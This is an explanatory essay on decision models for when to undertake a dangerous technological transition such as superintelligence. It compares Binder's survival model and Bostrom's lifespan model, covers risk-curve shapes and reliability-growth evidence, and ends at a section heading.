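# How preparation time changes the risk of a dangerous technological transition

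## What is a risk-reduction curve, and what is it weighed against?

Some technologies may bring a one-off risk of catastrophe when people first build or release them, and preparation can lower that risk. A risk-reduction curve, p(t), gives the probability that a society's transition to such a technology ends in catastrophe if it happens after t years of preparation. The main case in the literature is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, but the reasoning also applies to other technologies. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, gives biotechnology and geoengineering as other cases where a botched first use could do great harm and a successful one could offer lasting protection.

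Suppose a society can make such a transition today with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, or prepare for twenty years and make it with a 10 percent chance. Other dangers continue in the meantime, and a successful transition would end them. If those dangers pose a 0.1 percent risk each year, the society has a 98 percent chance of reaching year twenty and then a 90 percent chance of making the transition safely, for an overall chance of 88 percent, compared with 80 percent if it makes the transition today. If the other dangers pose a 2.5 percent risk each year, the chance of reaching year twenty is only 61 percent and the overall chance is 55 percent, so waiting is much worse even though p(t) is the same.

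AI researchers and companies are arguing over a choice of this kind. In *AI 2040*, a scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In their scenario, it would otherwise arrive in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the delay is meant to ensure the world is ready for superintelligence. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that safe development is possible. Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2040*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The two men disagree about how quickly p(t) falls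 and how much would be lost by waiting.

### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates with the time spent in a given condition. Asteroids are the standard example, because unless someone learns to deflect them, a large impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. A step risk comes from making a transition, and a society incurs it once, however long it waited beforehand. Bostrom compared it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, calls the creation of superintelligence perhaps the clearest candidate for a step risk. Toby Ord used the same distinction in *The Precipice* (2020) but called step risk "transition risk". The wiki entry credits the distinction to Bostrom but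 notes that Nick Beckstead mentioned it in 2013.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) illustrates both kinds of risk with a medical analogy. A patient with severe heart disease runs a small risk of death every day, and the risk adds up. Bypass surgery carries a much larger risk on a single day, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthier years. The patient may benefit from waiting for a more skillful surgeon but may also die before one appears. In the terms used here, the risk of dying in surgery is p(t), and the daily risk from the disease is the background hazard, h.

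According to the wiki entry, a step risk creates no presumption for or against postponement. Andy Fitch, interviewing Ord for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, described state risks as needing a response as fast as possible and transition risks as needing sustainable management. The wiki entry's reading is better, because postponement helps only if p(t) falls. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) discusses a case where it does not. If developing a technology consists of a series of dangerous experiments, each with its own fixed risk, then holding the same experiments at other dates leaves the total risk unchanged, so the curve is flat.

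Many technologies also carry both kinds of risk. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, but most of the danger has come since, from the possibility of war in each year that the weapons exist. Because p(t) covers only the transition itself, an analyst has to count any permanent hazard the technology leaves behind as a risk of the world after the transition.

### The background hazard

A hazard rate is the probability of an event per unit of time, given that the event has not yet happened. If the rate is a constant h per year, the chance of getting through t years without the event is e^(−ht). At 0.1 percent a year, that chance is 99 percent after a decade, about 90 percent after a century, 37 percent after a millennium and roughly 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 years. *What is existential security*, another Effective Altruism Forum text, therefore points out that even a very low yearly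 risk practically guarantees catastrophe eventually if it never declines. When the rate changes over time, the area under the hazard curve, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call cumulative risk, replaces ht in the formula.

Estimates of h depend heavily on which dangers an analyst includes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on the typical survival of mammal species and the record of large natural catastrophes, that puts the natural extinction hazard below 1 in 870,000 per year. That is at most about 1 in 8,700 over a century, so natural risk gives almost no reason to hurry. Human activity contributes more. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's long-term potential) at one in six over the next century, and attributed about ten percentage points of that to unaligned AI. The remaining seven points or so come to about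 0.07 percent a year, which is similar to Binder's illustrative figure of 0.1 percent. The agreement is weak support for Binder's figure because Ord's number is one scholar's judgment.

The hazard is far higher if it counts the deaths of individuals. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average, and so uses a mortality hazard of 1 in 40 per year, or 2.5 percent, which is 25 times Binder's figure. The gap comes mostly from a moral choice between prioritizing the survival of humanity, including future generations, and the survival of its present members. Binder points out that a state worried about its own survival would also use a higher hazard than humanity as a whole.

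Only dangers that the transition would remove belong in h, because a danger that continued at the same rate afterwards would give no reason to make the transition sooner. In Binder's account, waiting is more harmful because superintelligence could defend people against nuclear weapons, bioweapons and hostile AI systems. The value of h can also change over time. Bostrom suggests that AI systems just short of the decisive level could make the world more dangerous, for instance by giving more people the ability to make bioweapons, and that medical breakthroughs could make waiting less harmful.

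In 2014 Bostrom judged the existing state risk to be low, so that a decade's delay would add little risk and might considerably reduce later step risks. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of his book, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and have found no sign of a civilization spreading among them, so some step between a young star and such a civilization must be extremely hard. If that step still lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway superintelligence, since that too would spread visibly through space. The danger would have to come from something else, perhaps before superintelligence arrives. This is a reason to keep an open mind about h, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate. The hard step may lie in the past, for example at the origin of life, and participants in the reading group replied that an AI could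 destroy a civilization without then expanding into space.

Uncertainty about h also matters more for long waits than for short ones. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0.2 percent a year or zero. The average is 0.1 percent, and the chance of surviving a century is about 91 percent, almost the same as with a known rate of 0.1 percent. But the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about one half, compared with 1 in 22,000 at the known rate. A single average rate is therefore a fair approximation for delays of a few decades.

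### Interior optima and corner solutions

A risk-reduction curve and a background hazard together determine the overall chance of a good outcome for each possible crossing date. If that chance rises at first and later declines, the best date is at the peak, after a finite delay. This is called an interior optimum. An example is the heart patient whose best choice is to have the operation in eight months, when a better surgeon arrives.

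In other cases the best choice lies at one end of the range, which economists call a corner solution. If the overall chance falls from the first day, the society should cross at once. If it keeps rising however long the society waits, no crossing date is best and the society should never cross. Both corners occur in Bostrom's 2026 results. Immediate launch is best in most cases with a low initial risk, and never launching is best when the initial risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing. Which case applies depends on how fast p(t) falls relative to h, and therefore on the curve's shape as well as its starting height.

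### Five possible shapes

The simplest assumption is that each year of preparation removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. The continuous rate of this decline is r. If r is 10 percent a year, an initial risk of 20 percent falls to 7.4 percent after ten years, 2.7 percent after twenty and 1 percent after thirty. Binder uses a curve of this form.

Returns may diminish faster than that. Researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first, so the fraction of the remaining risk they remove each year may shrink. The risk might halve in five years, take another ten to halve again, and take another twenty to halve a third time.

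A third possibility is that the risk has a floor, f, and more preparation does not reduce it any further. A society might lower its risk from 20 percent to 4 percent and remain there, because some faults show up only in real use or because the safety analysis may be mistaken.

The decline may also come late. If researchers must complete a long series of steps in order, and partial results give little protection, the risk could stay near 20 percent for fifteen years and then drop quickly once they finish the last step. A society that gave up after ten years would have borne the downsides of waiting with almost no reduction in risk.

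Finally, the curve may turn upward. Preparation lowers the risk at first, but a longer delay can raise it again, for example by letting unused computing hardware build up, which would make the eventual transition more abrupt.

These shapes are hard to tell apart from early results. For example, a curve could start at the same height and slope as the steady decline of 10 percent a year but level off toward a floor of 4 percent. After five years, the risk would be 12.1 percent under the steady decline and 12.6 percent under the other curve, a difference no one could detect in practice. After thirty years, the risks would be 1 and 4.4 percent.

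The curve cannot be measured directly either. Ord told Fitch that accurately estimating a probability of around one percent might take a thousand trials, and there can be no second trial after an existential catastrophe. Estimates of p(t) have to rest on what he calls evidential probabilities, which combine the best available evidence with inductive reasoning and some forward thinking. The curve's shape therefore has to be inferred from theory and from the records of other technologies.

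### What a year of preparation contains

The variable t counts years, but years alone do not make a technology safer. Effort and access to the technology also matter. How much a year of preparation reduces risk depends on whether ten researchers or a thousand well-funded ones work on the problem, and on whether they can experiment on the actual system.

How much each input matters depends on the problem. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a future weapon that would make any later war far more dangerous. To prepare for it, nations would have to learn to avoid war, which might take decades of experience that greater intelligence could not much shorten. He thought controlling superintelligence called instead for foresight and theoretical insight, so the number of years might matter less than the intellectual progress made in them.

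Bostrom writes in the 2026 paper that before the decisive system exists, researchers can study its precursors and develop general theories and methods, but they cannot test the system because they do not know its exact design. Once it exists, they can run it under restrictions and probe its behavior. A delay before that point therefore allows different preparation than an equally long delay after it.

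Proposals for delay usually change several inputs at once. In the scenario from the AI Futures Project, the world also makes all AI research public and allows dozens of companies to catch up with the leading ones. More people could then study advanced systems than if research stayed closed for the same ten years. Any curve p(t) depends on an assumed plan for how society will use the time, so two analysts may disagree about the risk after ten years only because they assume different plans.

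### The assumption of a single date

The curve also represents the transition as happening on one date. Bostrom concedes in the 2026 paper that superintelligence may have no specific launch moment and may instead arrive through many advances and deployments across the economy. He assumes a single launch because it makes the structure of the choice easier to see, and he expects the main considerations to carry over to more complicated cases. Binder also assumes that any attempt to build the system succeeds, and argues that this simplification matters little as long as failed attempts have only minor consequences.

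Bostrom's assumption is reasonable if most of the danger falls within a short period. In 2014 he wrote that superintelligence might be a step risk if there is a fast takeoff (a rapid rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it). The assumption fits less well when a technology spreads gradually and people can withdraw it. Small early failures can then make later stages safer, and the total risk depends on how a society manages the whole process as well as when it begins.

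A single date also implies a single decision-maker. If several countries or companies can build the technology, the first to build it sets the date for everyone, so one country's restraint adds preparation time only until a rival would build it. Lifland argues that a slowdown of many years probably requires international coordination, because the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

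## When does waiting pay, and when is there a best date?

Binder's 2021 model is the simplest way to turn a risk-reduction curve into a date. One decision-maker can make the transition at any time and cares only about the chance that humanity survives. Until then, other dangers threaten extinction at a yearly rate h. A failed transition also means extinction, and a successful one ends the danger. Waiting therefore improves humanity's chance of survival as long as preparation raises the chance of a successful transition at a proportional yearly rate greater than h.

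### Binder's condition

A society that crosses at time t has to survive until t, which has probability e^(−ht), and then succeed, which has probability 1 − p(t). Its overall chance of a good outcome is

W(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t)).

Whether a little more waiting helps depends on whether W is growing. The survival factor shrinks at the rate h. The success factor grows at the rate −p′(t)/(1 − p(t)), where p′(t) is the slope of the risk curve and is negative while the risk falls. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add, so

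W′(t)/W(t) = −p′(t)/(1 − p(t)) − h.

Waiting therefore helps while the growth rate of the success probability, −p′/(1 − p), exceeds the background hazard h. Suppose the risk p is 20 percent and falling by 2 percentage points a year. The chance of success is then 80 percent and grows by 2/80, or 2.5 percent, a year. That is 25 times a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, so the society should wait. If the hazard were 2.5 percent a year, waiting slightly longer would make no difference.

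Dividing by 1 − p gives more weight to progress made while the risk is still high. Lowering the risk from 90 to 89 percent raises the chance of success by one tenth, from 10 to 11 percent, while lowering it from 10 to 9 percent raises the chance by only about one ninetieth. Since 1 − p is never more than one, the growth rate of the chance of success is at least the yearly drop in p. So with h at 0.1 percent, a society should keep waiting whenever the risk is falling by more than 0.1 percentage points a year, however high or low the risk is.

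If the growth rate starts above h and later falls below it for good, W rises at first and eventually declines, so it peaks at some finite date after the start (an interior optimum). If the growth rate is below h from the start and stays there, the society should cross at once.

Binder also shows that a constant positive hazard rules out waiting forever, because any chance of success is better than none, however dangerous the transition. The hazard limits shorter delays too. Even if waiting brought the transition risk to zero, the society would still have to survive the wait, so a delay of t years can beat crossing today only if e^(−ht), the chance of surviving that long, is larger than today's chance of success. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the limit is 223 years if the annual hazard h is 0.1 percent, and just under nine years if h is 2.5 percent.

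### The base case

Binder's own calculation assumes a steady proportional decline, p(t) = p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the risk today and r is the proportional rate of risk reduction. The slope is then −rp, and the condition for waiting becomes rp/(1 − p) > h. Rearranged, it says that the society should wait while its risk is above

p* = h/(h + r)

and cross when the risk reaches that level. The time needed to get there is (1/r) × ln(p₀/p*).

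If the starting risk is 20 percent, r = 0.1 and h = 0.001, then the best crossing risk is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. The society reaches it after about 30 years.

| Years waited | Transition risk | Yearly growth of the success probability | Overall chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.5% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 0.79% | 91.7% |
| 20 | 2.7% | 0.28% | 95.4% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 0.10% | 96.1% |
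| 40 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 95.7% |
| 60 | 0.05% | 0.005% | 94.1% |

At the best date, the total chance of failure is about 4 percent, and roughly three quarters of it comes from the thirty years of waiting. Halving the transition risk again would remove half a percentage point of risk, but it would take seven more years, which would add about 0.7 points.

The peak is also quite flat. Crossing ten years too early gives a result 0.7 percentage points below the peak, and crossing ten years too late gives one less than 0.4 points below. For errors of twenty years, the shortfalls are 4.4 and 1.1 points. Crossing early is worse because it misses the steepest part of the remaining decline in risk, whereas crossing late loses at most h per year. With these numbers, a society unsure of the exact date should lean towards a later one.

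The crossing risk depends mainly on the ratio of h to r. If preparation removed only 3 percent of the risk a year, the society should cross when the risk is 3.2 percent. Binder was surprised at how easily risks of a few percent could become a rational gamble for humanity.

The rule sets a level of risk at which to cross, so if the forecasts hold, a society that repeats the calculation every year gets the same date each time. One reader of Bostrom's online version worried that a model that gives a three-year delay would give another three years whenever someone ran it again, and launch would never come. That would happen only if the risk had not fallen in the meantime.

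### When looking one step ahead is misleading

Binder notes that the condition is only local, meaning it compares crossing now with crossing slightly later. A society that stops waiting once a slight delay is no longer worthwhile may miss a larger gain from waiting longer.

Mathematicians call this problem optimal stopping. Ano (2026), in *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems*, sets out the standard result, which goes back to Chow and Robbins. A one-step look-ahead rule stops as soon as the reward for stopping now is at least as large as the expected reward for stopping one step later. The rule is optimal if the problem is monotone, meaning that once stopping is at least as good as waiting one more step, it remains so at every later step. Otherwise, the decision-maker has to compare the reward for stopping now with the expected reward from the best plan for continuing, taking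 into account every later chance to stop.

The steady decline in the base case is monotone because rp/(1 − p) falls as p falls. Any curve on which the yearly drop in percentage points keeps shrinking is also monotone, including curves with smoothly diminishing returns and curves that gradually approach a floor. The local test finds the best date for all these shapes.

The local test can fail when progress stalls and then resumes. Suppose researchers cut the risk from 20 to 10 percent in five years, make no progress for twenty, and then solve a hard problem that brings the risk down to 1 percent by year thirty. With h at 0.1 percent, the growth rate of the success probability drops below h in year five. A society that relied on the local test would cross then, with an overall chance of success of 89.6 percent. Waiting until year thirty would raise that chance to 96.1 percent. The test does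 even worse if the curve is flat for the first fifteen years, because the society would then cross on the first day.

To compare two dates, the society needs the average growth rate of the success probability between them. In this example the average from year five to year thirty is 0.38 percent a year, so at year five it is better to wait until year thirty only if the hazard h is below 0.38 percent a year. When the growth rate passes through h several times, W has several peaks, and the society has to compare the values of W at those peaks with one another and with the value of crossing today.

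That comparison requires a forecast. In year five the society sees only that progress has stopped, but the right choice depends on whether a solution will arrive in year thirty or never. New evidence along the way complicates the choice further. Ano shows that in one family of stopping problems, where the decision-maker has to learn an unknown probability of success from the trials themselves, the monotone property generally no longer holds once the decision-maker updates on the results. The best rule then has to be found by working backwards from the final date.

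### Zero, falling and rising hazards

If h is zero and the curve always falls, there is no best date. W(t) is then 1 − p(t), which keeps rising, so the society could always improve its chances by postponing again and would never cross.

Even a tiny hazard restores a best date. If h is set to the previous section's upper bound on the natural extinction hazard, 1 in 870,000 a year, and the rest of the base case is unchanged, the society should cross after about 98 years. A hazard of 0.1 percent a year, which is 870 times as large, only brings the date forward to year 30. The date moves so little because each decade of preparation divides the remaining risk by 2.7. The 98-year answer therefore depends on preparation continuing to remove a tenth of the remaining risk every year for a century.

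When the hazard changes over time, the society should compare the growth rate with the hazard at that moment, h(t). *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that the hazard could rise while a society delays superintelligence, as other technologies such as synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology become more dangerous. If h starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every ten years, the best date in the base case moves from year 30 to about year 18, and the society should accept a transition risk of 3.3 percent instead of 1 percent.

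A falling hazard has the opposite effect. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting fifty years would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now, since the last 45 years would carry only about as much risk as four and a half years do today. If h fell towards zero faster than the transition risk did, the growth rate could stay above h indefinitely, and there would again be no best date.

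The 2022 paper also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of other existential risks. A high risk leaves more room for improvement, but under Binder's condition the decision depends on how fast the risk falls, which the rule leaves out. A transition risk of 50 percent gives no reason to wait if nothing people do in the meantime will lower it, while a risk of 5 percent gives a good reason if it is falling by half a percentage point a year and the hazard is 0.1 percent.

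### Counting years of life

In February 2026 Bostrom published a timing model with a different aim. It maximizes the expected remaining years of life of people now alive. Before the launch they face the mortality hazard mentioned earlier, m₀ = 1/40 a year. After a successful launch the hazard falls to m₁ = 1/1,400, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives an average of 1,400 years. Catastrophe at launch kills everyone. The launch risk again declines steadily, and if safety work removes a fraction g of it each year, the continuous rate is r = −ln(1 − g). The expected number of years for a launch at time t is

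E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies their chance of being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the slope of E to zero gives the best date,

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or an immediate launch if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

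The best launch risk is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is nearly Binder's rule, h/(h + r), with mortality as the hazard h. The two would match exactly if m₁ were zero. They differ slightly because the years people live while waiting have some value in this model and none in Binder's.

The length of life after success has little effect on the best wait, provided it is long. Bostrom told a reader that he had picked his figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years, and replacing 1,400 years with a million shortens it only to 9.1. But if success gave people just 60 years, compared with 40 without it, the best wait would about double to 19.5 years, because they would lose much less by dying before the launch. Bostrom's figures of 1,400 and 40 years also yield his result that launching immediately is better than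 never launching at any risk below 97 percent, but that result doesn't settle when to launch.

### Why slow and fast progress both favor early dates

The best wait first lengthens and then shortens as safety progress gets faster. The table shows this for an initial risk of 50 percent. Bostrom gives the waits for all of these rates except 5 percent. The wait for that rate and all the launch risks follow from his formula.

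| Risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

If safety work removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, the first year of waiting would lower the risk from 50 to 49.5 percent. That year, 2.5 percent of the people alive would die and lose their chance of a much longer life. This loss outweighs the reduction in risk from the start, and it continues to do so as the yearly reductions shrink. At this initial risk, waiting is worthwhile only when safety work removes more than about 2.3 percent of the remaining risk a year.

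Above that point, faster progress makes a lower launch risk worth aiming for, which lengthens the wait, but it also brings any given level of risk sooner, which shortens the wait. The first effect is stronger just above the threshold, and the wait peaks at about 9.6 years when progress is between 7 and 8 percent a year. At faster rates the second effect is stronger, because doubling r roughly halves the time needed to reach any given level of risk, while the level worth aiming for drops by at most half.

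Binder's model follows the same pattern over longer periods. In the base case, the society should cross at once if r is below 0.4 percent a year. The best wait reaches about 80 years when r is a little above 1 percent, then falls to 30 years at 10 percent and nine years at 50 percent.

So a short recommended delay is not evidence that the analyst expects the technology to be safe. An analyst who thinks that safety research achieves almost nothing can favor an early launch despite a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, and so can one who thinks that two years of research will reduce that chance to 1 percent.

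A higher initial risk lengthens the wait at any given rate of progress, provided there is some progress. At 10 percent a year, Bostrom finds a best wait of eight months for an initial risk of 20 percent and almost 16 years for one of 99 percent. (One entry in his published table is wrong, as a reader noticed: for an initial risk of 95 percent and 1 percent progress, the formula gives 31.4 years and the table 14.3.)

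The short waits also depend on assuming that people die at a constant rate of 2.5 percent a year, which corresponds to a reasonable average remaining life of 40 years. Real deaths cluster in old age, so far fewer than 2.5 percent of the people now alive will die in the coming year. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, a 2.5 percent rate would mean some 560,000 deaths a day, but the actual number, which Bostrom himself cites, is about 170,000, or close to 0.76 percent a year. Using that rate in the formula lengthens the best wait for a 20 percent initial risk and 10 percent yearly progress from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is slightly too high, because the death rate of people now alive will climb as they age, but the correction is still large.

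With this correction, the best date is still early when progress is very slow or very fast, but the threshold for waiting changes. At an initial risk of 50 percent, waiting is worthwhile if safety work removes more than about 0.6 percent of the risk a year, and the longest optimal waits last decades.

### Actors with a higher hazard of their own

Because the best crossing risk rises with h, an actor in more danger than humanity as a whole should, for its own sake, accept a riskier transition. Binder's example is a government threatened by nuclear war. If it puts its yearly chance of being destroyed at 1 percent and otherwise faces the base case, it would cross after about eight years, at a risk of 9 percent. For humanity, whose yearly hazard is 0.1 percent, crossing then would give an overall 90 percent chance of a good outcome, compared with 96 percent at its own best date.

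Bostrom points out that people who are old or sick should prefer earlier dates than people who are young and healthy, because they are less able to wait for better odds. In his formula, with a 50 percent initial risk and 10 percent yearly progress in reducing it, someone with ten years left would want a launch in about four months, while someone with sixty years left would want to wait almost thirteen years.

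Binder concludes that publicly spreading a safety technique might increase the danger if the technique lowered the risk enough for a self-interested actor to cross, but not enough for crossing to be right for humanity. This can't happen in the simplest case, where the risk declines steadily and the self-interested actor alone decides. That actor would have crossed at a 9 percent risk anyway, so a technique that lets it cross sooner at 6 percent leaves everyone better off.

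Spreading a partial solution can lower humanity's chance of a safe transition under other risk curves too. Suppose the risk of crossing now is 12 percent, and a breakthrough in five years will cut it to 1 percent. A government with a 1 percent annual hazard would wait, because waiting raises its overall chance of success from 88 to 94 percent. Now someone publishes a technique that lowers today's risk to 5 percent but doesn't change the risk after the breakthrough. The government now has a 95 percent chance if it crosses at once, so it no longer waits, and humanity's chance drops from 98.5 to 95 percent. Whether spreading a partial solution is dangerous therefore depends on how much further the risk would fall with waiting, and on who could cross early.

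Competition strengthens the incentive to cross early. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyzes a race between two actors who would both suffer from a catastrophe. Each would suffer the same harm whether it or its rival caused the catastrophe, so the harm cancels out when an actor compares deploying first with letting the other do so. Rational actors may then deploy even when the gamble has a negative value for them. Greater potential damage does not deter them, and it widens the range of conditions in which this happens. Tan finds two remedies: making actors liable for unsafe deployment, and having them share the prize so that being first matters less. Binder's self-interested government waits until its own best date, but an actor in Tan's race may deploy sooner. The cancellation is most convincing if each side expects the other to deploy soon and at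 a similar level of risk. A government that thought a rival would hold back, or would be much more careful, would still have a reason to wait.

### Whose survival counts?

Binder and Bostrom use almost the same risk curve, but their different objectives lead to very different dates. With an initial risk of 20 percent and yearly progress of about 10 percent, the best wait is 30 years under Binder's objective, humanity's survival, with a hazard of 0.1 percent, and eight months under Bostrom's, the expected lifespan of people now alive, with a hazard of 2.5 percent. Critics of Bostrom's paper have focused on his choice of objective.

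In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects to a "single-minded focus on people alive today", which he finds out of character for a philosopher whose earlier work did much to draw attention to future generations. He also objects that the model counts well-being but leaves out most of what people want. Many people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with a substantial chance of human extinction, and the calculation leaves out any concern they have for people not yet born. A reader of the online version added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality.

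In his replies, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the focus on existing people as the correct view, all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible position, to be worked out separately before it is combined with the rest. His earlier papers took a wider perspective that includes everyone who might ever live, and his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile from that perspective if they lower existential risk. He added that governments in practice act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they give all possible future people equal weight.

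Another reader calculated how much the assumption matters by supposing that people now alive would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20 percent initial risk and 10 percent yearly progress, the launch moves from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk of catastrophe at launch falls from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. Expected lifespan changes slowly around its peak, so a modest concern for the future justifies a long delay and a much safer launch.

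This calculation largely supports the critics about Bostrom's specific dates. Studying one moral view at a time is a good reason to build such a model, but it does not justify relying on the model's dates, because few people hold that view in its pure form and a small departure from it shifts the answer by a decade. The objection does not change the general condition. Someone who cares about future generations still has to compare how fast preparation improves the odds with how fast waiting destroys what they value, but will use a lower h.

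Haggstrom also has an objection that holds for any value of h. He thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. Both models assume a single decision-maker with a settled objective. Under Bostrom's formula, people with ten years left to live and people with sixty would choose dates more than a decade apart, and the model has no procedure for deciding between them.

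## How quickly do the returns to preparation diminish?

The thirty-year wait in the base case depends on risk falling at a constant proportional rate, r. If r instead shrinks as researchers use up the easier improvements, a society could make almost the same progress at first and still face a much more dangerous transition, even if it chose the best date for it.

### Exponential and power-law decline

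When r is constant, the risk declines exponentially and every halving takes the same time. In a power-law decline, r shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the time already spent, so every halving takes longer than the one before. A simple example is

p(t) = 20% / (1 + t/10).

This curve starts at the same height as the base case and initially falls by the same 2 percentage points a year. Its proportional rate of decline is 1/(10 + t), which is 10 percent at the start, 5 percent after ten years and 2.5 percent after thirty. The first halving takes ten years, the second twenty and the third forty. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the two curves compare as follows.

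| Years waited | Risk, exponential | Risk, power law | Overall chance of success, exponential | Overall chance of success, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 10% | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| 20 | 2.7% | 6.7% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 96.1% | 92.2% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 95.7% | 92.2% |
| 60 | 0.05% | 2.9% | 94.1% | 91.5% |

On the power-law curve, the best date is near year 36, when the risk is about 4.4 percent and the overall chance of success is 92.3 percent. The society waits only six years longer than in the base case but accepts more than four times the risk.

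Diminishing returns can shorten or lengthen the best wait, depending on h, the annual hazard during the wait. When h is 1 percent, the best wait is about five years on the power-law curve and eight on the exponential one, because progress on the power-law curve soon becomes too slow to justify the danger of waiting. At the natural extinction hazard of 1 in 870,000 a year, the best wait is about 1,300 years on the power-law curve and 98 on the exponential one. The best wait grows with the logarithm of 1/h under exponential decline but with its square root under this power law, so under the power law a society in almost no danger would have reason to keep reducing the risk for centuries.

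A society that mistakes one curve for the other loses much less by keeping to a planned date than by waiting for a target level of risk. Suppose it expects risk to decline exponentially, but the decline follows the power law. If it still crosses in year 30 as planned, its overall chance of success is within 0.1 percentage points of the best available. If it instead waits for risk to fall to the base case's 1 percent, it crosses after 190 years, and its overall chance falls to 82 percent, hardly better than crossing today.

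### Slow starts

Progress may also follow an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then slowing down again. In a simple version, the first ten years of work achieve nothing and the base-case decline begins in year ten. Applying the local test would lead to crossing on the first day, with an 80 percent chance of success, but the full comparison shows that waiting about 40 years is better, with an overall chance of 95.1 percent.

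At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the flat decade lowers the overall chance by only about one percentage point. It matters more at higher hazards. Without the flat decade, waiting is worthwhile at any hazard below 2.5 percent a year, but with it, waiting is worthwhile only below about 0.73 percent.

Nobody can be sure that progress will begin on schedule. The society could give the research ten years and then cross if nothing had changed, which would lower its overall chance from 80 to 79.2 percent. With these numbers, the attempt is worth making if progress has more than about a 5 percent chance of starting in year ten. If the research has produced nothing by then, the decision becomes harder, because the same argument supports waiting another decade but the failure is also some evidence that the decline will never come.

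### How failure rates fall in tested machines

Engineers have long measured how failure rates fall as they test a product and repair its faults, and their records give some evidence of which shape is realistic. Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, found that several complex mechanical and electromechanical systems improved at similar rates during development. When he plotted the average running time per failure so far against total running time, with both axes logarithmic, the points lay close to a straight line. Many engineers have since seen the same pattern in other products, according to the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency.

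A straight line on such a plot means a power law. If N(t) is the number of failures by time t, then

N(t)/t = k t^(−α),

where k is a constant and α is the growth slope. The current failure rate is (1 − α) k t^(−α), so it falls with the same exponent. *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, a note in NASA's archive of technical reports, puts α usually between 0.2 and 0.6 and gives a fit of 0.283 for one set of 56 failures. With a slope of 0.283, engineers need almost twelve times as much testing to halve the failure rate. They need about three times as much at 0.6 and 32 times as much at 0.2.

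These slopes are less favorable than the exponent of 1 in the power-law example above. If the risk curve had the same starting risk and slope but an exponent of 0.4, the best date would be near year 32, with a transition risk of 8.3 percent and an overall chance of success of 89 percent.

Duane's t is testing time, though, and a society can do more testing in some years than in others. If total testing grows exponentially, a power law in testing becomes an exponential decline in calendar time, so r stays constant. With an exponent of 0.4, holding r at 10 percent for thirty years would require total testing to grow about 1,800-fold.

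Engineers also disagree about whether the power law is the right description. Jaaskelainen (1982), at Nokia, found that models with exponentially declining failure rates, which give curved lines on Duane's plot, also agreed well with practice. According to the NASA note, reliability growth more often stops at some point, whereas Duane's formula assumes it continues throughout the test period. Duane's plot also uses a cumulative average, which smooths out sudden changes, so a straight line can hide jumps in reliability.

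### When to stop testing and release

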